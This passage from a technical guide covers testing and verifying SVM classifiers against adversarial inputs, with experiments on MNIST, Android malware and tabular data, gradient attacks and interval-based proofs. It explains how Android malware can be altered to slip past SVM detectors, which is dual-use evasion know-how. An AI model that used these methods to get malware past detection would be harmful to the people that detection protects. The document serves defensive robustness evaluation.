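Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often this happens on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the training image of a different digit that matched it most closely after a slight shift and rotation, then used that image as a guide for changing the original within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

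With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the program changed the label people gave to 21% of the digits, and hand editing changed it for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the program changed it for 37% and hand editing for 88%. The labelling was reliable, since all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

The team then tested a neural network proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, its answer matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that every image within 0.4 of the original keeps the original label, and people gave many of these images a different one.

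A quick check on the data would not have exposed this problem. If the SVM gives two inputs different answers and is stable at both, their L∞ balls cannot overlap, so the inputs must be more than 2δ apart. Any δ that breaks this condition for two correctly classified examples is certainly too large. However, two different digits usually have some pixel that is nearly white in one and nearly black in the other. That puts them almost 1 apart, so the check allows δ to approach 0.5, although people had already begun to change their labels at 0.3.

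A better distance will not solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always ranks inputs of the same class as closer than inputs of another class is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could then classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The size of change that a robustness claim can safely cover also varies with the data. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about 0.1, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 photographs.

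For SVMs on MNIST, a δ of 0.03 is a tenth of the smaller limit in this experiment, so the bigger concern is that the set is too small. In other applications, the same δ can be too large. If a faint spot on a medical scan differs from the surrounding tissue by 0.02, a ball with δ = 0.03 contains the same scan with the spot removed. An assessor who ranks SVMs by how often they are stable over that ball would favor those that ignore the spot.

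### Feature vectors and the objects behind them

With images, an attacker who has the file can usually set each pixel separately. With malware, the SVM receives only a list of features, and the attacker has to change the program those features are extracted from. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use "problem space" for the real objects and "feature space" for the lists of numbers that represent them.

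Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on a real attack. The attacker can use only certain transformations, such as adding code. The altered object must keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these constraints often changes features the attacker did not want to change. For instance, a new function call may need parameters and supporting code that add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

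Pierazzi and colleagues tested the idea on about 170,000 Android apps, using the two linear SVMs from the study by Demontis and colleagues: the Drebin detector and Sec-SVM, a version with limits on its weights. Drebin caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. For each SVM, they produced an undetected variant of every app it had caught, excluding apps that caused errors in their software. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter.

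Evading Sec-SVM required more changed features, as its designers intended, but the app variants that evaded it were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded the other SVM. One piece of added code can change many features, so a limit on the number of changed features is a bad measure of the attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that such limits overstate the robustness of Sec-SVM. A proof that covers at most 15 changed features would be of little use if a single realistic addition changes 30.

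A proof in feature space can still rule out real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on the real object exists only if there is also an attack in feature space that respects the limits on how real changes can affect the features. So if a verifier shows that no feature vector within those limits changes the classifier's output, no real change can either. This guarantee holds only if the verified set contains every feature vector a real change could produce, including its side effects. Including impossible vectors doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can make a proof fail or lead engineers to reduce accuracy for protection they don't need. Omitting a possible vector is worse because the proof can then succeed even though a real attack works.

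For malware, a robustness claim sometimes needs no limit on the size of the change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that an attacker can alter almost any feature extracted without running a program just by adding content to the program. The paper therefore studies monotonic detectors, whose maliciousness score never falls when features increase. A linear SVM has this property if a positive score means "malicious" and no weight is negative. Its set P(x) then contains all possible additions, however large, and a file it flags stays flagged after any of them.

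This protection makes detection less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and detected 13% less on average. The protection also does not cover an attacker who removes incriminating features, or who starts from a harmless app and adds just enough malicious code to do damage. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) keeps a conventional bounded set of input changes for its statistical guarantee but also tests its classifiers on programs with rewritten code. These tests can reveal gaps in the set, but they do not extend the guarantee to rewritten programs in general.

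Tabular data raise the same problem in a simpler form. Software often stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 (one-hot encoding), so red, green and blue become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An L∞ ball of radius 0.05 around red contains (0.95, 0.05, 0), which is not a colour, and leaves out green. A larger box can include green, but Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, show that even the smallest box containing red and green also contains (0.3, 0.7, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). When they added a representation that admits only legal categories, their verifier proved stability for at least as many people as without it in every comparison.

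They defined three sets of allowed input changes, based on type of feature. In the first, selected numerical features may each move by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, sensitive categories such as gender may take any value while everything else stays fixed. The third combines the two, but its printed definition is a union, which strictly covers either kind of change but not both together. An assessor should state whether the robustness claim covers both kinds at once, since an SVM's classification can be stable under each kind separately and still change when both occur.

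### Setting the limits feature by feature

An assessor can start by listing each feature with its unit, its valid range, and the people or faults that could change it. Features that can only change together need a rule connecting them. Measurement error and attacker access then determine what the set of input changes must contain, and expert labelling determines how large the set can be.

The natural evidence for measurement error is repeated readings of the same object or the tolerance in the sensor's specification. Random noise often has no hard limit, so the assessor has to decide how much of it to leave out. The share of inputs left out grows with the number of features. If δ covers 99.9% of the noise in each pixel and the pixels vary independently, the chance that a noisy 784-pixel image has at least one pixel out of range, and so falls outside the set, is 1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁴, or about 54%.

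If an attacker can edit the stored record, the claim should cover all valid values of every field they can edit and hold the other fields fixed. Sensor tolerance should not set the range in this case. If the attacker can only alter the physical object, the right range is somewhere between sensor tolerance and all valid values, and the assessor may need to try the alterations and record the sensor's readings.

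Experts then check whether the altered inputs still belong to their original class. The study by Tramèr and colleagues offers a workable design, which is to mix altered cases with unaltered ones, hide which is which, and fix the required level of agreement in advance. The altered cases should be deliberate attempts to change the true class. At a limit of 0.4, editing by hand changed more than twice as large a share of labels as the program did, so weak attempts can make a set of allowed changes look acceptable when it is too large.

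Sometimes sensor error or an attacker can easily change an input enough that experts would label it differently. Shrinking δ would then make the proof look better, but the proof would leave out changes that can occur in use. The system instead needs a remedy such as a better sensor, another feature or tighter control over who can edit the data.

### An illustrative patient alarm

All the numbers in this example are invented. A linear SVM reads five features from a patient monitor and raises an alarm when the score is positive. The designers rescale each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1.

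| Feature | Range before scaling | Allowed change | Reason | Change after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 30–230 beats per minute | ±4 | Spread of repeated readings | ±0.02 |
| Blood oxygen | 70–100% | ±3 points | Tolerance of the probe | ±0.10 |
| Temperature | 34–42 °C | ±0.2 °C | Tolerance of the thermometer | ±0.025 |
| Age | 18–98 years | None | Locked patient record | 0 |
| Probe site | Finger or ear | Either | Staff may enter the wrong site | Full switch |

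Suppose the weights are 2 for heart rate, −6 for blood oxygen, 1.5 for temperature, 1 for age, 0.1 for a finger probe and −0.1 for an ear probe. A patient with a finger probe and an oxygen reading of 90% scores 0.8, so the alarm sounds.

If an assessor applies δ = 0.03 to every feature, the score can fall by 0.03 × 10.7, or 0.32. The lowest score is 0.48, so the SVM is stable. But this ball includes inputs where age, which is locked, changes by 2.4 years and where the probe is 3% on the ear. It allows oxygen to change by only 0.9 points, less than a third of the probe's tolerance.

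Within the table's limits, heart rate can lower the score by 0.04, oxygen by 0.60, temperature by 0.04 and the probe site by 0.20. Together they lower it by 0.88, to −0.08, which silences the alarm. Raising δ to 0.10 for every feature would include the oxygen error in the ball, but it would also allow heart rate to change by 20 beats per minute and age by 8 years, and would still exclude the switch from finger to ear.

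The experts also need to check the oxygen limit. This limit describes measurement error, so the patient's condition is the same whether the probe reads 90% or 93%. If clinicians would want an alarm at 90% but not at 93%, the probe is too imprecise for this case, and the hospital needs a second measurement or a better probe before it needs a robustness proof.

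## Testing an SVM by attacking it

After choosing the perturbation set P(x), an assessor can search it for an input that changes the SVM's classification. For a two-class linear SVM, a formula gives the best attack, so the assessor doesn't have to search. Most attacks on SVMs with curved boundaries follow the slope of the score. These attacks work well against some SVMs but stall on others that are just as vulnerable.

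### How the search works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular attack for this purpose, according to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). For an input x that the SVM classifies correctly, PGD runs as follows.

1. Choose a loss, a number that rises as the SVM comes closer to a wrong answer. With two classes, −y·f(x) will do, where y is the true class, −1 or +1.
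2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move x a short way along it, so that the loss rises. For an L∞ ball, attackers usually move every feature by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. If the new point lies outside P(x), replace it with the nearest point inside. For an L∞ ball, this just means cutting each feature back to its allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the class changes or the budget of steps runs out.
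5. If the class has not changed, start again from a random point in P(x).
6. After attacking every test input, count those that the SVM still gets right. Their share of the test set is the empirical robust accuracy.

With more than two classes and one-versus-one voting, a gradient-based attack has to compute its loss from the pairwise scores behind the votes, one rival class at a time. The vote count changes only when one of the SVMs flips its decision, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow.

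*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, applies projected gradient descent (PGD) to an RBF SVM with two features, three classes and γ = 100. The SVM classifies 99 of 100 test points correctly. The attack may move a chosen point by up to 0.4 in L2 distance, and it changes the point's predicted class after computing the gradient 39 times. A variant that searches along each direction for a good step length needs only 6 gradient computations. The tutorial then repeats the attack with limits from 0 to 1 and plots accuracy against the limit. The SVM is already highly vulnerable at 0.1, the smallest non-zero limit tried.

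### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that the SVM is unstable at the attacked input, however crude the search was. The assessor can check feature by feature that the altered input belongs to P(x), then run the SVM on it to see the wrong answer. A failed attack proves only that one search, with particular settings, found nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

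Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the inputs tested, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it. Suppose an SVM classifies 970 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of them and attack B breaks 250, with 100 in common. The score is 67% against A alone and 72% against B alone. Together the attacks break 450 inputs, so empirical robust accuracy is 52%. An assessor who reported the lower of the two scores, 67%, would omit the 150 failures that only B found.

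### How the gradient of an RBF SVM vanishes

The gradient of ‖x − x_i‖² with respect to x is 2(x − x_i), so by the chain rule the gradient of the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), is −2γ(x − x_i) exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²). Adding up the support vectors with their weights, and dropping the constant b, gives the gradient of the score:

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ α_i y_i (x − x_i) exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

Each support vector adds a term to the score's gradient along the line between itself and x. To lower the score, the attacker moves x away from support vectors of class +1 and towards those of class −1. A support vector with weight 1 at distance r adds a term of size 2γr·exp(−γr²), which fades very fast with distance when γ is large.

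| γ | Pull at distance 4 | Pull at distance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.00067 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0000000000001 |

The polynomial kernel has no such problem at long range. Its gradient is d(x_i·x + c)^(d−1) x_i, which contains no exponential decay.

An attack can handle a small gradient by ignoring its length and taking steps of a fixed size, as the sign rule for L∞ does. But very small numbers can round to exactly zero. In single-precision arithmetic, the RBF kernel rounds to zero when γr² reaches about 104, which for γ = 0.5 means a distance of about 14.4. If every support vector is farther than that from the input, the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

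Following the gradient can also move an attack away from the decision boundary. Suppose an SVM has one feature, b = 0, and two support vectors, each with weight 1: class +1 at x = 1 and class −1 at x = 2. The boundary is at 1.5 for every γ. An attacker who starts at 0.9 and may move by up to 0.7 has a P(x) from 0.2 to 1.6, and any value above 1.5 changes the predicted class.

With γ = 1, the support vector at 2 affects the slope of the score more than the one at 1 does. The slope is −0.46, so the attacker moves right and crosses the boundary. With γ = 10, the kernel value for the support vector at 2 is only 0.0000056, so the slope depends mostly on the support vector at 1, just to the right of the starting point. The slope is now +1.8, so the attacker moves left, away from the boundary, and ends at 0.2 with a score of 0.0017. The score has fallen from 0.9 almost to zero but is still positive,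 so the attack has failed even though P(x) contains successful inputs. The direction reverses at γ ≈ 2, and above that value, taking more steps or smaller ones makes no difference.

Random restarts help here. About 43% of P(x) lies to the right of 1, and the gradient leads to the boundary from any of those points, so the probability that five random starts all miss is only 6%. Restarts are less likely to help with 784 features, because random changes to many features largely cancel out.

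### An attack that failed on SVMs it could have beaten

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often this happens on real data. They attacked RBF SVMs trained on pairs of MNIST digits, on pairs of digits from USPS (a set of 16 × 16 scans from US envelopes) and on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. They counted an attack as successful if the SVM misclassified the altered input within 30 steps, because they judged that after more steps the changes would be obvious to a person.

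These are their results for MNIST 3s and 4s.

| γ | Test accuracy | 3s the attack turned into 4s | 4s the attack turned into 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

As γ increases, the attack goes from always working to almost never working, while accuracy hardly changes. The drop can be abrupt. When the attacker tried to make the SVM read 1s as 2s, success fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. On USPS, success in turning 6s into 7s fell from 92.9% at γ = 0.01 to 8.2% at γ = 0.06, with accuracy at 99.7% throughout. On Spambase, the share of spam that got through fell more gradually, from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100, and accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. Against linear SVMs on MNIST, the attack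 succeeded every time.

Some of the successful attacks needed large changes. When Han and Rubinstein limited the change to 0.3 per pixel and 39.2 in total (an average of 0.05 per pixel), the attack turned only 34.5% of 3s into 4s at γ = 0.01, down from 100%. The success rate still fell as γ rose.

They also found a quick way to predict these rates without running an attack. For each support vector, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class and checked whether it was within 2/√γ. In the 3-versus-4 test, this was true of every support vector at γ = 0.01, but of fewer than 1 in 200 at γ = 0.125, where 2/√γ is about 5.7. Most of the space between the classes is then beyond the range of both classes' support vectors, and the gradient there gives the attacker little information.

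Han and Rubinstein concluded that a well-chosen γ makes an SVM more robust to gradient-descent attacks without reducing its accuracy. This is correct as stated, but their second attack shows that it is little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

The second attack is for SVMs with several classes, which score each class and predict the one with the highest score. Plain gradient descent lowers the top score f₁, but moving away from the training data also lowers the runner-up's score f₂, so the ranking may never change. Han and Rubinstein instead used gradient descent on the quotient f₁/f₂, which by the quotient rule moves the input along f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁. When both scores are positive and f₁ is much larger, this direction gives most of the weight to raising f₂.

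On all ten MNIST digits with γ = 0.5, plain gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of images, while the quotient attack succeeded on 100% against each of five SVMs trained on different data. The quotient attack's average total change was about 18, or 0.023 per pixel, almost the same as in the cases where plain descent had worked. An assessor who had tried only plain descent would have reported that about three quarters of the images resisted attack.

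On USPS, the quotient attack raised the success rate from 38.2% to 71.2%. It did worse there because the runner-up's score was always negative, which makes the formula also raise the original class's score. For the same reason, the attack rarely got an MNIST digit classified as a 0. Han and Rubinstein doubled that success rate by turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0. With only two classes, the quotient is constant and the attack cannot run. Han and Rubinstein's low success rates for pairs of digits therefore remain unexplained. Those SVMs may be hard to fool in general, or only with the method they used.

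### Steering the attack towards real examples

Biggio and colleagues had anticipated the problem in their study of PDF malware. Training does little to constrain an SVM's score far from all the training data, where there is no evidence about either class. Gradient descent can drift into such a region and stop at a local minimum where the score is still positive. Even if the score there is negative, an attacker working from a surrogate cannot assume that the real SVM's score is negative too.

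Their remedy was to change what the attack minimises. From the score they subtracted an estimate of how densely legitimate files occur around the current point:

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, x_i)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files, d is the total difference in keyword counts, and λ sets the density term's weight. They used h = 10, so the term fades slowly. At a distance of 5 it is still exp(−0.5), or 0.61, whereas an RBF kernel with γ = 1 has fallen to 0.000000000014. The density term can therefore supply a direction where the score supplies none, and it leads towards files that the SVM is likely to classify as legitimate because they resemble legitimate ones.

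Adding the density term made the attack evade an RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more often. It made the attack less effective against linear SVMs, because their gradient already points in the best direction and the extra term only diverts the attack from it. Biggio and colleagues also attacked a linear SVM with an image of a handwritten 3. Gradient descent without the density term soon produced an image that the SVM classified as a 7 but that hardly resembled one. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

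### From misleading gradients to standard attack suites

Researchers on neural networks learned the same lesson. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that had no proofs but were supposed to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven had good results because their gradients were missing, random or too small to use. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits originally specified for each defence.

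One of their techniques applies to SVMs behind a preprocessing step. If software rounds each feature before passing it to the SVM, tiny changes to the input don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the rounding as usual but compute the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

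*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacked thirteen more defences. For each one, the researchers looked for possible weaknesses in the paper and code, built a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) concluded that most proposed defences had failed against stronger attacks.

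Tailoring attacks takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps twice as long as the limit on the change and check progress at intervals. When progress slows, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend the suite as a minimum test and do not claim that passing it is enough.

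The two PGD versions use different losses. The usual one, cross-entropy, converts scores into probabilities, and its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. This can be a problem for attacks on SVMs because SVM scores have no natural unit. If the correct class leads another by 2 points, the gradient carries a factor of about 0.12. Multiplying every score by ten reduces that factor to 0.000000002, which a computer may treat as zero. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first- and third-ranked scores, so the scale cancels. It needs at least three classes. For a two-class SVM, an attacker can avoid the problem by attacking f(x) directly.

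### Kernel machines compared with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much broader test. They compared neural networks with kernel machines, which compute a score as a weighted sum of kernels, as an SVM does, but may be trained differently. Besides SVMs, they trained kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error, and kernel logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy. They also included random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel with many randomly generated features and run faster. The main kernels were the Gaussian and the Laplacian, which decays with distance instead of squared distance.

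The researchers used images from Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters in the MNIST format), QMNIST (an extended MNIST), and two sets of colour photographs. They ran two attacks, PGD with 100 steps and the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's PGD, and reported whichever gave the lower accuracy. They call the second attack AutoAttack, but it is only one of the four attacks in that suite, and they did not run the others, which include Square Attack.

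Kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained neural networks as the limit on the change grew. In the most striking result, on KMNIST with a limit of 40/255 (about 0.157) per pixel, Gaussian kernel logistic regression still classified 73.4% of images correctly. Two neural networks trained to resist attacks scored 28.0% and 20.1%, and the Gaussian SVM scored 16.2%. Elsewhere in the paper, a Gaussian SVM scores only 3.89% under PGD on the same data with the same limit. If both figures describe the same SVM, the lower one is the better estimate, since each is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

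To check for misleading gradients, Yadav and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. Each trial shifts all the pixels at once in random directions, then in the opposite directions, and compares the two losses. SPSA averages 16 or more trials to estimate the gradient. PGD uses the exact gradient, so it should do at least as well unless that gradient is misleading. These are some of their results on KMNIST at 40/255.

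| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | After PGD | After SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1% | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.5% | 11.4% | 69.2% |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 92.3% | 12.5% | 42.7% |
| Laplacian random features (50,000) | 89.4% | 71.2% | 8.1% |

The order is reversed for the random-feature classifier. It appears by far the most robust of the four under PGD, but SPSA succeeds on nearly every input. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the Laplacian kernel, whose random features include some extremely high frequencies that make the exact gradient uninformative. They warn against taking this classifier's PGD results at face value. But relying on SPSA alone would overstate the Gaussian SVM's accuracy under attack by 55 points.

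The 73.4% for Gaussian kernel logistic regression is suspect too. It is close to the 71.2% that proved illusory on the same data, and the table of SPSA results for this model covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST. Yadav and colleagues chose the model's kernel width from four values, equivalent to γ = 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.03. On MNIST, plain gradient descent mostly failed against Han and Rubinstein's two-class SVMs when γ was 0.125 or higher. This is a reason to try other attacks, but because the data and training differ, it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

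SPSA could miss this kind of failure anyway. Its nudges were at most 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, so it estimated the slope at almost the same point where PGD computes it. Fine ripples in the score don't stop SPSA, which is why it succeeded against the random-feature classifier. If the score is flat over a wide area, or slopes away from the boundary, SPSA will do no better than PGD. Square Attack, the quotient attack or a density term would be a more informative check.

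Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this unlikely, because a kernel machine's score should be smooth enough for gradient methods to work well. Han and Rubinstein's experiments give good reason to doubt this. Although the RBF score is smooth, their first attack failed on three quarters of the images on which their second attack succeeded.

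### What to look for in an attack report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains a checklist of common mistakes in this kind of testing, along with a warning that meeting every item is neither necessary nor sufficient. Useless defences can pass it. A report on an SVM should at least let another person repeat the attacks and judge how hard the assessor tried. That requires the following:

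- the set P(x), and what the attacker knows about the SVM
- the kernel, γ, C and any preprocessing
- each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts
- results for each input, so that an input counts as broken if any attack broke it
- at least one attack that uses no gradients and one designed for this particular SVM
- the successful adversarial examples themselves

The report should also show how accuracy falls as the limit on the change rises. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is not working properly, two of which would show up in this curve. A larger limit should break more inputs, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the input with one from another class. In Han and Rubinstein's 3-versus-4 test at γ = 0.5, the attack failed on about 95% of the 3s, but they stopped it after 30 steps. Letting it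 continue without a limit would have helped show whether it was stuck or only slow. The other signs are that one big step beats many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, or that an attack without gradients beats one with them, as happened with the Laplacian random features.

A successful attack gives engineers a concrete adversarial example, which a failed proof may not. They can inspect the example, run it on the installed system and keep it as a test for the next version. If an expert judges that the altered input no longer belongs to its original class, the engineers learn that P(x) is too large.

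Attacks can also test changes that nobody has described in a form a verifier can handle. A tester can rewrite a malicious app, draw a line across a digit or photograph an object under a different lamp, then run the whole system and check the output. Yadav and colleagues did something similar with tabular data, using CaFA, an attack that extracts rules from the data about which combinations of values can occur, then adjusts each altered record until it satisfies them. On Adult, a census dataset, kernel ridge regression classified 72.4% of records correctly before the attack and 51.2% after it, at the smallest limit tested. A neural network fell from 84.3% to 64.2%. Adult was the only dataset in the study on which the researchers found kernel machines less robust than neural networks.

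Attacking an SVM before trying to prove it robust can save time. Yadav and colleagues needed 15 to 20 minutes to attack a ten-class kernel machine at every limit they tested. If an hour of attacks makes the SVM misclassify more inputs than the application can tolerate, the assessor can send it back for redesign without attempting a proof.

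## Proving that no attack in the set can succeed

Even if every attack tried on an SVM fails, a better one might still succeed. A verifier instead calculates the furthest the score could move towards the wrong class for any input in the perturbation set P(x). If the score cannot reach zero, no input in P(x) changes the SVM's answer.

### A lower bound on the score

A two-class SVM is stable at x if the minimum of ŷ·f(x′) over all altered inputs x′ in P(x) is above zero, where ŷ is the class predicted for x, either −1 or +1.

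Any attack gives an upper bound on this minimum. If it reaches an input where the product is 0.5, the minimum is at most 0.5. A verifier computes a lower bound. If that bound is 0.2, the product is at least 0.2 at every input in P(x). This rules out every attack in the set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A lower bound of −9 is inconclusive, because the true minimum could be positive or negative.

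A verifier is sound if it never declares an unstable input stable. It is complete if it can prove every stable input stable, so that a failed proof means the input is unstable. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier that never declares anything stable is sound and one that declares everything stable is complete. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, whereas many useful tools are incomplete and sometimes raise false alarms about correct programs.

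SVM verifiers are usually sound but incomplete. An assessor who combines such a verifier with an attack can get one of three results for an input: a proof that it is stable, an adversarial example that shows it is unstable, or neither.

### Why two-class linear SVMs have an exact answer

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. Adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7], and multiplying [1, 2] by −2 gives [−4, −2]. To verify an SVM, the verifier replaces each feature with its allowed range and computes the score, which gives a range that contains every score the SVM can produce on P(x).

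For a two-class linear SVM in the form w·x + b, this range is exact. Each feature appears once, and the features vary independently in an L∞ ball or a frame, so a single input in P(x) can minimize every term at once. Ranzato and Zanella proved that the verifier is therefore complete. It gives the same verdict as the formula for the linear flipping distance, and when a proof fails, setting each feature to the end of its range that moves the score furthest toward the other class produces an adversarial example.

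Whether interval arithmetic gives exact bounds depends on how the program writes the score. Suppose an SVM has one feature x between 0 and 1, and two support vectors contribute 2x and −x to a score of 2x − x + 0.5. This simplifies to x + 0.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic on the longer version gives [0, 2] + [−1, 0] + 0.5, or [−0.5, 2.5], and the proof fails because the lower bound is negative. That bound comes from setting x to 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which is called the dependency problem. Ranzato and Zanella avoid it for linear SVMs by first combining the support vectors into the weight vector w.

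### How voting loses completeness

With more than two classes, exact answers for every pairwise SVM do not guarantee an exact answer for the vote. Ranzato and Zanella's verifier gives each class a range of possible vote counts. If a pairwise SVM provably chooses the same class throughout P(x), that class gains a guaranteed vote; otherwise, both classes gain a possible vote. The proof succeeds when the predicted class has more guaranteed votes than any rival could receive. With ten digits, nine guaranteed votes are enough, because each rival can then receive at most eight.

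Ranzato and Zanella give an example, with five classes and only two inputs in P(x), in which the verifier cannot prove that a stable SVM is stable. Class 1 wins the vote at both inputs with three votes, and no other class has more than two at either. But class 1 loses to class 5 at the first input and to class 4 at the second, so only two of its votes are certain. Each of class 5's four contests is a win at one input and a loss at the other, so its range runs from zero to four votes. The vote ranges do not record which results occur at the same input, so the verifier cannot rule out class 5.

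For linear SVMs, a method that takes more computation could recover completeness. Each pattern of pairwise results is a set of linear inequalities, and a standard linear program can test whether any input in an L∞ ball satisfies them. But 45 undecided SVMs would allow up to 2⁴⁵ patterns, or about 35 trillion, so the method is practical only when the first pass leaves few SVMs undecided.

### Intervals on a curved boundary

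With a nonlinear kernel, the decision function cannot be rewritten as w·x + b, so the dependency problem returns. Ranzato and Zanella demonstrate this on their two-feature SVM, over the square around (5, 1) with δ = 1 described earlier. The kernel is (x_i·x)², the offset b is 3.33, and the weights below already include the sign of each support vector's class.

| Support vector | Signed weight | Range of (x_i·x)² | Where its contribution is lowest |
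|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 1,024 to 3,844 | (4, 0) |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 1,024 to 3,600 | (6, 0) |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 1,024 to 2,500 | (6, 2) |
| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 676 to 2,916 | (4, 2) |

At (5, 1) the score is 1.64. Interval arithmetic adds the offset to the four lowest contributions to get −9.23, and to the four highest to get 12.74. The proof fails because −9.23 combines contributions from all four corners of the square, and no input can be at all four at once. The actual lowest score in the square is 0.89, at (6, 1.2).

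That lowest point lies on an edge of the square, between two corners. Checking only the corners would give a minimum of 0.93, which is too high. When the decision boundary is curved, a corner check can miss an adversarial example. For an image with 784 pixels, the set of allowed attacks also has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check.

The RBF kernel has the same difficulty. Suppose each of 784 pixels differs from the matching pixel of a support vector by 0.3, with γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.03. Each difference can then range from 0.27 to 0.33, so the squared distance ranges from 57 to 85 and the kernel value from 0.014 to 0.057. This fourfold range is exact for one support vector. But the kernel values for different support vectors reach their extremes at different images, and interval arithmetic adds these extremes as if one image could produce them all.

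### Keeping track of shared features

Affine forms reduce this error by recording how each quantity depends on the features. In the one-feature example, the program writes x as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. The score 2x − x + 0.5 becomes (1 + ε) − (0.5 + 0.5ε) + 0.5, which simplifies to 1 + 0.5ε. Both occurrences of x use the same ε, so their ε terms partly cancel, and the range is exactly [0.5, 1.5].

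Squares need an approximation. For the four-support-vector SVM, the features are 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. The first support vector's square is

(47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² = 2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)²

The last part is not linear, but it always lies between 0 and 225, so the program replaces it with 112.5 plus an error of at most 112.5. It does the same for the other three squares, multiplies each result by its weight and adds everything up. The large ε₁ and ε₂ terms mostly cancel, leaving about 1.70 − 0.68ε₁ with an error of at most 0.88. The score is therefore at least 0.14, which proves that the SVM is stable.

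Ranzato and Zanella print a slightly narrower range, [0.20, 3.07], because they calculated the bounds of each squared remainder only from its values at the corners of the square. For example, (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² is either 1 or 225 at the corners, but it is 0 in the middle. The corrected range is wider but still positive. This recalculation and the others in the table use their printed weights.

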